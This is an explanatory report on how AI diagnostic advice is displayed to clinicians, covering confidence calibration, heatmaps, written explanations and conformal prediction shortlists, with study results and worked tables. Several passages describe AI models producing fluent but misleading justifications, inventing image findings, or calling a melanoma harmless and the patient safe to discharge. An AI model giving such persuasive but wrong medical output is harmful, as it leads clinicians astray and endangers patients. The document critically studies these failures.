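Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes per case, as long as many entire consultations. A general practitioner would not have time to do that for every patient with a sore throat, but she could ask for advice on the few patients who puzzle her and read it after they have left. She often knows which patients those are, and most can come back or have another test. For the other patients, the software could interrupt her only when its diagnosis is serious and missing from her list, though she might then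 take the absence of an alert as reassurance.

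## Choosing what is shown with the advice

The designer can add something beside the words "possible consolidation" on the emergency doctor's screen, usually a confidence score, a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that most influenced the software), similar past cases or a written explanation. Each is meant to help the doctor judge the advice, but it can do so only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. If it looks equally convincing either way, she may follow the advice more often without getting better at telling when it is wrong.

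| Display | What the doctor would have to learn from it | Why it may persuade her anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Nothing about this film, so she has to know how often the tool is right on films like it | She trusts a tool that is usually right, including when it errs |
| Confidence score | How likely this answer is to be right | A precise number looks reliable even if nobody has checked it |
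| Heatmap | Whether the software relied on something irrelevant, such as a tube or a marker | Colour over the lung looks sensible whether or not the lung is infected |
| Similar cases | How films with other diagnoses look, or how often the tool was right on such films | Examples that all share the AI's diagnosis can only support it |
| Written explanation | A claim she can check against the film or the record | Fluent prose can justify almost any answer |

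Almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes "placebic" explanations, which raise trust just by being there, even if they have little content. In its own test, users welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not clearly change how much advice users accepted or how confident they felt.

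### When "90% confident" means nine in ten

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Among 100 films that the software marks as 90% confident, about 90 answers should be right, and among 100 that it marks as 60% confident, about 60. (Lee and See used "calibration" for a user's trust in a system. Here it describes the system's own number.)

Suppose the question is whether a film shows pneumonia, and the doctor alone would be right on 80 of the 100 films marked 90%. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, the result depends on what the 90% is really worth:

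| 100 films marked "90% confident" | Software right on 90 | Software right on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Films on which they disagree | 26 | 38 |
| Software right, doctor wrong | 18 | 14 |
| Doctor right, software wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Right answers if she always follows the software | 90 | 70 |
| Right answers if she keeps her own | 80 | 80 |

The clinician gains ten right answers by deferring if the score is calibrated but loses ten if it is inflated, and she can't tell from the screen which is true. If the score is too low, she will reject advice she should have taken.

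A confidence score can also be calibrated without helping the doctor spot the software's errors. If software is right on 80% of films and gives every film a score of 80%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show the doctor which films it is more likely to have got wrong. A buyer should ask whether the scores match how often the software is right, and also whether they are clearly lower on the films it gets wrong.

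Confidence scores can mislead when a tool is used on new kinds of images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested an AI that had performed well on X-rays from the collection used to develop it. On 21 examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital, it was right on only 12. In one examination that showed an abnormality, it reported none, with 99.3% confidence. One such error doesn't prove poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated tool would be wrong about seven times in every 1,000 answers at that confidence level, but it shows why clinicians should still look at the X-ray when the score is high.

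A hospital can check calibration by grouping its own cases by displayed score and counting the tool's right answers in each group. It needs many cases in each group, because a tool that is right 80% of the time will get at least 18 out of 20 right about one time in five, and so look at least 90% accurate.

Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out, but users may still base their own confidence on the AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The kind of explanation they received did not affect their confidence.

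Calibration doesn't solve the double counting described earlier, because even a well-founded 90% may rest on a shadow that the doctor has already seen.

### Where the software looked

A heatmap can reveal an error if the software relied on the wrong part of the image. If the colour lies over a metal marker in the corner of the film, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But if the software relied on the right shadow and misclassified fluid as infection, the heatmap will look much as it would for a correct answer. The doctor may then take it as evidence that the diagnosis is right, although it only shows which part of the image the software used.

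*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level. Showing them heatmaps of the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used recovered little of the loss.

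Rainey and colleagues tested the effect of a heatmap separately from the effect of an AI's answer. Their 94 participants (54 student and 40 qualified radiographers) each assessed three of the 21 examinations. They looked for an abnormality first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no answer and its percentage confidence.

| Accuracy | Unaided | After the heatmap | After the yes-or-no answer |
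|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59% | 53% | 49% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 51% | 53% | 65% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 69% | 66% | 64% |

The heatmap alone barely helped participants, even when the AI was right. On examinations with an abnormality, average accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap and rose to 72% after they saw the AI's yes-or-no answer. The fall may have occurred because participants who saw only coloured patches had to guess whether the software had classified them as diseased. The yes-or-no answer clearly improved accuracy when the AI was right, while the losses in accuracy when it was wrong could be due to chance.

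The experiment's design favored the yes-or-no answer. Participants always saw it last, and they judged the heatmaps one image at a time but saw all of an examination's images before judging the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing more images. Many participants also worked on mobile phones, where hairline fractures are hard to see.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians made more false diagnoses with heatmaps than with any other display. They did best with a box around the finding and a written report, but 32% of their diagnoses were still false and another 20% partly false. Each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis per display, so a few hard images could have changed the ranking.

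In the mammography experiment by Pesapane's team, by contrast, heatmaps roughly halved the errors that wrong advice caused. But if the researchers changed the AI's grades without altering the heatmaps, the mismatch could have alerted people reading the mammograms, a warning they would not get when a real tool makes a mistake.

### Four displays for diagnosing skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports the largest comparison of displays, in two experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and decided whether each mark was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible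 diagnoses, as free text, for each of 12 photographs.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's answer with its confidence score
- the answer with a heatmap
- the answer with three similar images that shared the AI's diagnosis
- the answer with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

Participants also differed in whether they saw the advice before or after answering. The AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs for each lay person and on about 79% for the physicians. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. A physician's answer counts as accurate if the first diagnosis listed was right.

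| Display | Lay people, right advice | Lay people, wrong advice | Lay people, all advice | Physicians, all advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

For lay people, the display that helped most when the advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. With every display, the loss from wrong advice was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain from right advice. If people had behaved the same way with a worse AI, each display would have stopped helping once the AI's accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. So the explanations seem to have made people follow the advice more often without making them much better at choosing when to follow it. Written explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was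 right five times out of six.

There is only moderate evidence that written explanations and the plain answer differ in their effects. The gap between results with right and wrong advice was wider with written explanations (p ≈ 0.03), but neither the extra gain from right advice nor the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant by itself.

The explanations Xu and colleagues produced were unlikely to expose a mistake, because GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis a separate image classifier had chosen. It received the photograph and the diagnosis, with instructions to give concise reasons and list only criteria it was certain of. When the classifier called one unusual but benign mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. This is a real warning sign of melanoma and was roughly true of the mole, but a lay person had no way to know that some harmless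 moles also look like this.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, but lay people do not seem to have noticed differences in quality. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did, and by 11 or 12 points more than heatmaps did.

### Were the physicians resilient?

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by only 0 to 2 points with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted it. When the advice was right, physicians shown written explanations gained about 10 points less than those shown the plain answer, those shown similar images about 5 less and those shown heatmaps about 4 less, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The plain answer also included a confidence score, so the result does not support showing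 the answer alone.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's account of the contrast. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, because they had to identify an unfamiliar rash from one photograph without a history. Wrong advice could therefore turn few right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy would not fall if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

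The same problem affects the count of "deferential" physicians, whom Xu and colleagues define as those who were right only when the AI was right. Each physician had two or three cases with wrong advice. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of these cases would get all of them wrong about 74% of the time, and so count as deferential. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students, which suggests that expertise gives some protection.

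Written explanations did help physicians judge how accurate they were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could matter even if their diagnoses are no better, because a physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about written explanations. In this randomised experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed the same 20 patients. They read a short description of each case, viewed at least one CT or MRI image, and typed their diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a short answer, as a ranked list of five diagnoses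 with a justification for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreed with right diagnosis | Agreed with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

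(The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues reported agreement separately for correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, agreement means giving the first diagnosis on it.)

Only the step-by-step group clearly outperformed the radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval for the difference, 5.3 to 19.2 points). It scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the group shown five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

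The agreement figures support only part of that conclusion. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong diagnoses far less often than those shown a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those shown a short answer. They also agreed with right diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained mistakes, so faulty reasoning was not making them reject the advice. The clearest finding is the danger of the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, which discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

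Some of the advantage over the short answer comes from better advice rather than better presentation. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In these cases, radiologists scored 90% with the short answer, 96% with five diagnoses, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 78% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The second comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the cases where the format changed whether the AI was right.

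The original comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing how to configure a language model, because a prompt that improves the diagnosis is worth having whatever the reason. It is less useful for deciding whether to show clinicians the reasoning. A designer could have the model reason step by step and display only its conclusion, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why the two experiments disagree

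The studies generated their explanations in different ways. In the skin study, GPT-4V generated a justification for a diagnosis that another system had already made. In the radiology study, GPT-4 generated the diagnosis and the reasons together, so asking for reasons could improve the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the written steps may still not be the ones the model actually used.

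The readers also differed in what they could check. A radiologist could compare a statement about liver masses with the case description and knew enough to judge whether it supported the diagnosis. A primary care physician who read that a rash had a typical border had only the photograph and limited experience of the disease to judge by. Finally, the conflict may be smaller than it appears, because chance could explain all the differences between displays among the physicians in the skin study.

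*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the task matters. The researchers gave lay people visual puzzles, in which a pattern has a missing piece, and verbal logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 60% of each. For each display, the researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with right ones.

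| Task and display | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles, probability for each option | 76% | 38% |
| Verbal logic, answer only | 63% | 28% |
| Verbal logic, probability for each option | 55% | 35% |
| Verbal logic, written explanation | 89% | 48% |

On the visual puzzles, written explanations came with high agreement and the lowest recovery, a worrying combination for designers. The differences in recovery were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and each group had only 20 people. The written explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

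In a separate experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. The answer raised accuracy on the visual puzzles from 37% to 50%. The explanation barely changed accuracy (49%) but raised people's average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

On the verbal questions, language-model explanations raised both agreement and recovery. People who read them got 72.5% of answers right, compared with the AI's 60%, so they achieved complementarity. A likely reason is that readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is about as hard to check as the pattern itself. If so, written explanations should be more useful for a drug interaction or a set of blood results than for a faint shadow on an X-ray, but nobody has tested this by giving the same clinicians both kinds of case.

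Even explanations that people can check may only make them agree with the advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants successfully overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore helped, but there was no sign that they improved participants' judgement about individual cases.

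Explanations that refer to specific evidence seem more promising than general reasons. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that such explanations increased appropriate switching by 12% in a question-answering task. They also let a careful reader check the evidence. In the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, one planted error was a diagnosis of motor neurone disease in a woman whose symptoms and antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle weakness. According to Bihorac, the AI's text supported the wrong diagnosis with results from an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that nobody had given the physicians. Anyone who looked for those results in the case would have found them missing. A designer could make this check easier by linking every cited finding to its place in the record and marking any finding that isn't there.

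Images are harder to protect in this way, because a model can describe a feature that isn't there. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) gives examples of medical image models that invented visual findings and reasoned from them coherently to a wrong diagnosis. Progress in language models has not removed the problem. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, showed 200 biopsied skin lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each chose the right diagnosis from six options for 42% of the lesions, compared with 62% for an image classifier built on a 2015 design. Both language models called one melanoma on an ear a harmless growth and considered the patient safe to discharge. A hospital that wants written explanations for skin images may therefore have to choose between a language model that writes well and a classifier that is more often right, or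 combine them as Xu and colleagues did and accept the weakness already described.

### Explanations and perceived autonomy

Explanations might also affect whether clinicians feel free to decide. *The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations that came with either a detailed rationale or a minimal explanation. Average perceived autonomy was lower with the detailed rationale (3.73) than with the minimal explanation (3.84). One might expect the opposite, since a doctor who is given reasons can weigh them instead of taking an order.

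The difference in reported autonomy was small (d = −0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). If one student were picked at random from each group, the one with the detailed rationale would report less autonomy about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Students with detailed rationales still had positive attitudes to AI.

The effect was stronger in men than in women and in more extraverted students, disappeared among those aged 23 to 25, and reversed in those most open to new experiences. Testing many such traits will produce some differences by chance, so these results are a poor basis for tailoring a display to a clinician's personality.

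The experiment is a reason to ask clinicians the same question, but its results can't be assumed to apply to them. Business students have no professional training against which to judge the AI's reasons, and they aren't responsible for a patient. Most clinicians are also older than the age at which the effect disappeared. An emergency doctor who can see that the AI's explanation is wrong about the image may feel more in control after reading it, while one who finds the explanation hard to rebut may feel pressured.

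A doctor can feel less free for a good reason. If she learns from the explanation that the same shadow appears on an old film, she has fewer reasonable choices than before and may report less autonomy as a result. The ratings also don't measure whether the students decided better or worse.

To find out what happens in medicine, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to short or detailed explanations, make some of the advice wrong, and record the clinicians' answers and how free they felt. A third group could open the explanation only when they wanted it. They might feel less pushed than clinicians who are shown a detailed explanation for every case, but some would leave it closed when it would have exposed an error.

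## Limiting the options or withholding the advice

All the displays in the previous section leave the emergency doctor free to give any answer. Software can instead let her choose only from a short list, such as pneumonia, heart failure or a clot in the lung. Another approach, selective prediction, hides the AI's output when it is likely to be unreliable. Both are meant to prevent errors without relying on clinicians to recognise wrong advice, which they often fail to do.

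### Building a shortlist

A prediction set is a shortlist that software builds to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The usual method is conformal prediction. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain its most common version in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. This version needs past cases with known answers that the model did not learn from. Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases, each with one of five causes of breathlessness, and wants its lists to contain the true cause 95% of the time.

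1. Score the past cases. For each one, the software subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly on that case.
2. Choose a threshold. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. (The rule is to add one to the number of cases, multiply by the desired coverage and round up, so 100 × 0.95 = 95.) Suppose the 95th score is 0.92.
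3. List every answer that passes. For a new patient, the software lists each diagnosis that would score 0.92 or less, which means each one with a probability of at least 8%.
4. Require the clinician to choose from the list. This step is the designer's decision and not part of conformal prediction.

Suppose the model gives the breathless man a 55% chance of pneumonia, 24% of heart failure, 12% of a clot in the lung, 6% of a flare-up of chronic lung disease and 3% of a collapsed lung. His list will contain the first three. If it gives another patient a 95% chance of pneumonia, the list will contain only pneumonia. *Eye2Gene*, a system for inherited eye diseases, uses the same principle. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* explains that easy cases get very short lists, ambiguous cases get longer ones, and asking for higher coverage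 makes all the lists longer.

The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the threshold comes from how the model performed on real cases. But a poor model will need long lists to reach 95%, and the extra entries may be implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with several experts' answers for the same images. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

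### What 95% coverage means

The coverage guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If they do, a new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old scores. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024), coverage is at least the chosen level and, with 99 past cases, at most one percentage point higher.

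These limits describe an average over many possible sets of past cases, but a hospital has only one set. With 99 cases, its actual coverage could easily be from 90% to 98%. With about 500, the number used in a 2025 study of skin lesions, the range narrows to about 93% to 97%.

Coverage is also an average over patients. Lists could contain the correct diagnosis for 97% of routine patients but only 77% of those who have had lung surgery, and still reach 95% overall if one patient in ten has had surgery. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe the method as giving personalised measures of uncertainty. The skin-lesion study, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, describes an uncertainty bound for each individual that is useful for personalised healthcare. A doctor can't conclude from a list marked "95%"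 that this patient has a 95% chance of having one of the listed diseases. Hospitals can set separate thresholds for groups such as surgical patients if they have enough past cases in each group.

The guarantee fails if the patients or the equipment change. A new scanner or a bad influenza season can make the old scores a poor guide, and nothing on the screen will show that this has happened.

A prediction set also leaves out information that a calibrated probability would give. Hullman and colleagues note that it doesn't show which of its entries are more credible, so clinicians have to find their own way to choose between them. They cite a proof that prediction sets are ideal for people who want the best result in the worst case, but doctors wouldn't approach every decision that way.

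### When a shortlist improves accuracy

If the expert must choose from the list, her accuracy is the share of cases in which the list contains the correct answer (its coverage) multiplied by how often she picks that answer when it is listed. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone. With 95% coverage, she picks the correct answer in 85% of the cases where it is listed, so her overall accuracy is about 81%. With 80% coverage, the lists are shorter and that share rises to 92%, but her overall accuracy is only about 74%.

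| Out of 100 cases | No list | 95% coverage | 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth among the available answers | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Right answers | 70 | 95 × 0.85 = 80.75 | 80 × 0.92 = 73.6 |
| Net gain on cases where the list contains the truth | – | 14.25 | 17.6 |
| Right answers that the list rules out | – | 3.5 | 14 |

(The last two rows assume that she alone is right equally often whether or not the list contains the truth.)

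The shorter lists make each choice easier but lower a clinician's overall accuracy, because they omit the correct answer four times as often. When it is missing, she cannot give it even if she knows it. Her accuracy therefore cannot exceed the lists' coverage, which is the share of cases in which they include the correct answer.

She should also compare her result with the AI's. If the AI's first choice is right 82% of the time, the hospital would get more right answers by accepting it than by having her choose from the longer lists.

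Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose a way to limit how often a list causes this kind of harm, where the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. A hospital chooses the highest share of harmed cases it will accept, and the method finds thresholds that keep harm below that share. It needs only the answers that experts gave without a list. Using answers from two earlier studies, they found that accuracy and harm trade off, so the threshold with the best average accuracy may harm more patients than the hospital will accept.

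The method assumes that shortening a list never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one, as long as the right answer stays on the list. Nobody can test this directly. If it holds, all the harm comes from cases where the list omits the right answer, and the harm is 3.5% in the example with 95% coverage. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that shorter lists don't lower average accuracy when they contain the right answer, but this gives only a range for the harm, from 3.5% to 32%. The upper limit adds the 28.5% of cases in which the list contains the right answer and the expert alone would be wrong.

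The list of options that gives the highest accuracy may be unacceptable because it can leave out the most likely answer. De Toni and colleagues describe an example with three possible answers, which could be diseases with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the patient has the first disease, the expert guesses among the listed options. She sometimes mistakes the second and third for the first, but never for each other. She is right 49% of the time if the list contains all three diseases, and 60% of the time if it contains only the second and third.

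Conformal prediction could not produce that list, because it adds answers in order of probability. De Toni and colleagues use the example to show that standard prediction sets are not always the best lists for a human, and they developed an algorithm to look for better ones. But in a clinic, the better list in this example would guarantee a wrong diagnosis for every patient with the most common disease.

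### Letting people leave the list

One possible solution is to let clinicians override the AI's list of options. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested an override with 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 judgements. Participants sorted digitally distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. Some had to choose from the AI's list, while others saw the same list but could also select "Other" and give any answer. Without help, participants were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI was right 84.8% of the time.

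People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could override it, at every competitive level of coverage. De Toni and colleagues explain that people who could override the list sometimes found the correct answer outside it, but erred more often when the correct answer was on the list, either by going outside the list or by choosing the wrong entry.

An override could easily make the invented expert less accurate. With 95% coverage, the list omits the truth in five of every 100 cases. If she uses the override to get half of those right, she gains 2.5 right answers. But she would also have picked 80.75 right answers from the list, and if she overrides more than 2.5 of those, or about 3%, she ends up less accurate overall. With 80% coverage, she could gain ten right answers, so she would have to lose more than about 14% of her right answers from the list before her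 accuracy fell. An override is therefore more useful when lists often miss the truth.

That matters because coverage can fall without warning. Suppose a new scanner lowers the coverage of the expert's lists from 95% to 80%, but the lists get no shorter. If she still picks the correct answer 85% of the time when it is listed, her accuracy with a binding list will be 68%, below the 70% she achieves alone. If she could override the list, she could correctly answer some of the cases where it omits the truth, and the hospital could notice that overrides had increased. The records from a binding list would show no such change, because every answer would come from the list.

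The photograph experiment is weak evidence about doctors because the participants were not experts, their mistakes had no consequences, and they had no information about the pictures that the AI lacked. An emergency doctor may have such information. Knowing that the man's leg has been swollen for a week, for example, would justify choosing a diagnosis outside the list.

An override also helps only if the clinician suspects that the list is incomplete. The closest medical evidence is the note-labelling experiment by Levy and colleagues, in which some medical students and graduates gave up or settled for a near match when the list lacked a label they expected the software to have.

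A hospital also has to choose the coverage level, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed an algorithm that finds the best one by trial. If a person picks the correct answer from a list of six, the algorithm infers that she would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. If she misses it, the algorithm infers that she would have missed it on a longer list too. Each response therefore gives information about at least half of the settings still to be tested. The algorithm relies on the same untestable assumption as the method for limiting harm, and it requires the correct answer for each case, which in medicine may take weeks to establish or never be known.

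### Fighting an imaginary wildfire

Treatment often involves a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested binding lists on this kind of task with a computer game. Each of the 1,600 participants played ten games on a map of 100 forest squares. At every step, the player chose one burning square to extinguish, and the fire then spread at random to some neighbouring squares.

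An AI that had learned the game scored every burning square. The software faded out the squares with low scores, and players could not select them. A single setting controlled how close to the top score a square had to be to stay selectable. At one extreme, players could choose only the highest-scoring square, and at the other, any burning square.

With the best setting, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Players lost a point for every square that caught fire, so about 30% fewer squares burned than without help. The players and the AI together achieved complementarity, even though the AI alone was much better than people alone.

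Most of the 30% came from making people play more like the AI. Human judgement added the last 2.3%, and that figure may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the best of many settings using results from the same games. The experiment did not measure whether players felt in control.

Straitouri and colleagues call it a toy game and recommend tests on real tasks. A doctor treating sepsis faces a similar series of choices, but a patient can react in ways no earlier patient did, and the only right treatment might then be one that is faded out.

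### One option or several

The clearest evidence on how people feel when their options are restricted comes from *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), in which 274 people recruited online watched ten videos of a drone flying by itself. Each video ended in an emergency, such as a failing battery or an obstacle ahead, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left only one, two, four or all six selectable, depending on the group, and greyed out the rest.

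In the nine scored rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. People with one option could therefore fail a scored round only by not choosing in time. They were more accurate and faster than every other group, but this doesn't show what would happen with an AI that makes mistakes. If the AI had greyed out the right action in one round out of five, people with one option could not have scored above 80%.

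Participants with one option reported feeling less autonomous than each of the other groups, and found the work less meaningful than those with two or six options. The groups with two, four and six options did not clearly differ from one another. Limiting the options did not affect motivation.

The loss of autonomy grew after the first decision, though not steadily. On a seven-point scale, people with two options rated their autonomy higher than people with one, by 0.3 points after the first decision, 1.0 after the fifth and 0.6 after the ninth. The study used only ten short videos, so we can't infer from it how a year of such work would affect a clinician.

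Conformal prediction lists a single answer in exactly the cases that are easy for the model. A doctor using a good system might therefore spend much of her day confirming the only diagnosis listed. A designer could always show at least two answers without lowering coverage. But if the second answer is never plausible, the doctor has no real choice. Faas and colleagues warn that such pseudo-choices could be an unethical way to make people feel autonomous.

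Among participants with at least two options, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy. However, participants learned whether the drone had survived before they rated their autonomy, so success may have made them feel more in control. The result does not show that making clinicians feel more autonomous would make them more accurate.

The photograph, wildfire and drone experiments did not test anyone as a clinician. A specialist who has spent ten years learning to read X-rays may resent a faded-out diagnosis more than a member of the public resents a greyed-out drone command. Faas and colleagues suspect something similar about expert pilots, but did not test any.

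### Lists that only advise

Advisory lists let clinicians choose something else without taking any extra step. In one test of such lists, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025), 402 American primary care physicians read about two patients. One had chronic back pain and had asked for more oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began to order it, an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. The other patient had a painful hip, and the plan was to refer them to a surgeon. The suggestion was to make the referral and also try another anti-inflammatory drug.

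Physicians who saw one alternative chose it in 44.0% of decisions. Those who saw two or more chose one of them in 62.1%.

| | One alternative | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |

For the back-pain patient, the researchers offered some physicians three or four alternatives instead of two, which made no further difference. The proportion who switched was 55.2% with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. If physicians had clicked at random, they would have switched more often with each extra option.

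Altinger and colleagues found no sign of the effect reported in a well-known experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which physicians were less likely to choose a drug when offered two (28%) than when offered one (47%). Redelmeier and Shafir attributed this to the difficulty of choosing between the two, and their finding has encouraged designers to keep lists short.

Their experiment measured which plan physicians chose, not whether they chose well. All the alternatives were similar drugs with similar risks, and the researchers designed the cases so that keeping or changing the plan would both be reasonable. No AI was involved, and the patients were fictitious. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken the larger group as a hint about which group was better.

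If so, the choice of which diagnoses to list is itself a form of advice. A list with three kinds of pneumonia and one entry for heart failure might push a doctor towards pneumonia, even if heart failure is the most likely single diagnosis. A designer could group similar answers under one heading to avoid this, but nobody has tested whether that would work for diagnoses.

Advisory lists can also narrow a clinician's thinking even when she is free to give an answer that isn't listed, as the list of five diagnoses seemed to do in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. But lists can also help, as in a study cited by Straitouri and colleagues of a Google tool that uses patients' histories and photographs to list possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

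| | Binding list | List with an override | Advisory list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers allowed | Only those listed | Those listed, or any other after an extra step | Any |
| If the truth is missing | The clinician is certain to be wrong | She must suspect it and take the extra step | She must suspect it |
| Risk when the truth is on the list | She picks the wrong entry | She also leaves the list when she shouldn't | She also ignores the list or follows its first entry |
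| Participants in the experiments | Lay people | Lay people, and medical students and graduates | Primary care physicians and radiologists |

No experiment has compared all three with the same clinicians and cases. For the emergency doctor, the arguments against a binding list seem decisive for now. The list's coverage could fall unnoticed, and she often has information the software lacks. Standard conformal prediction also assumes that exactly one answer is right, but the man may have both pneumonia and a pneumothorax. A binding list is easier to defend when mistakes do little harm and someone else will catch them, as in sorting routine referrals by clinic.

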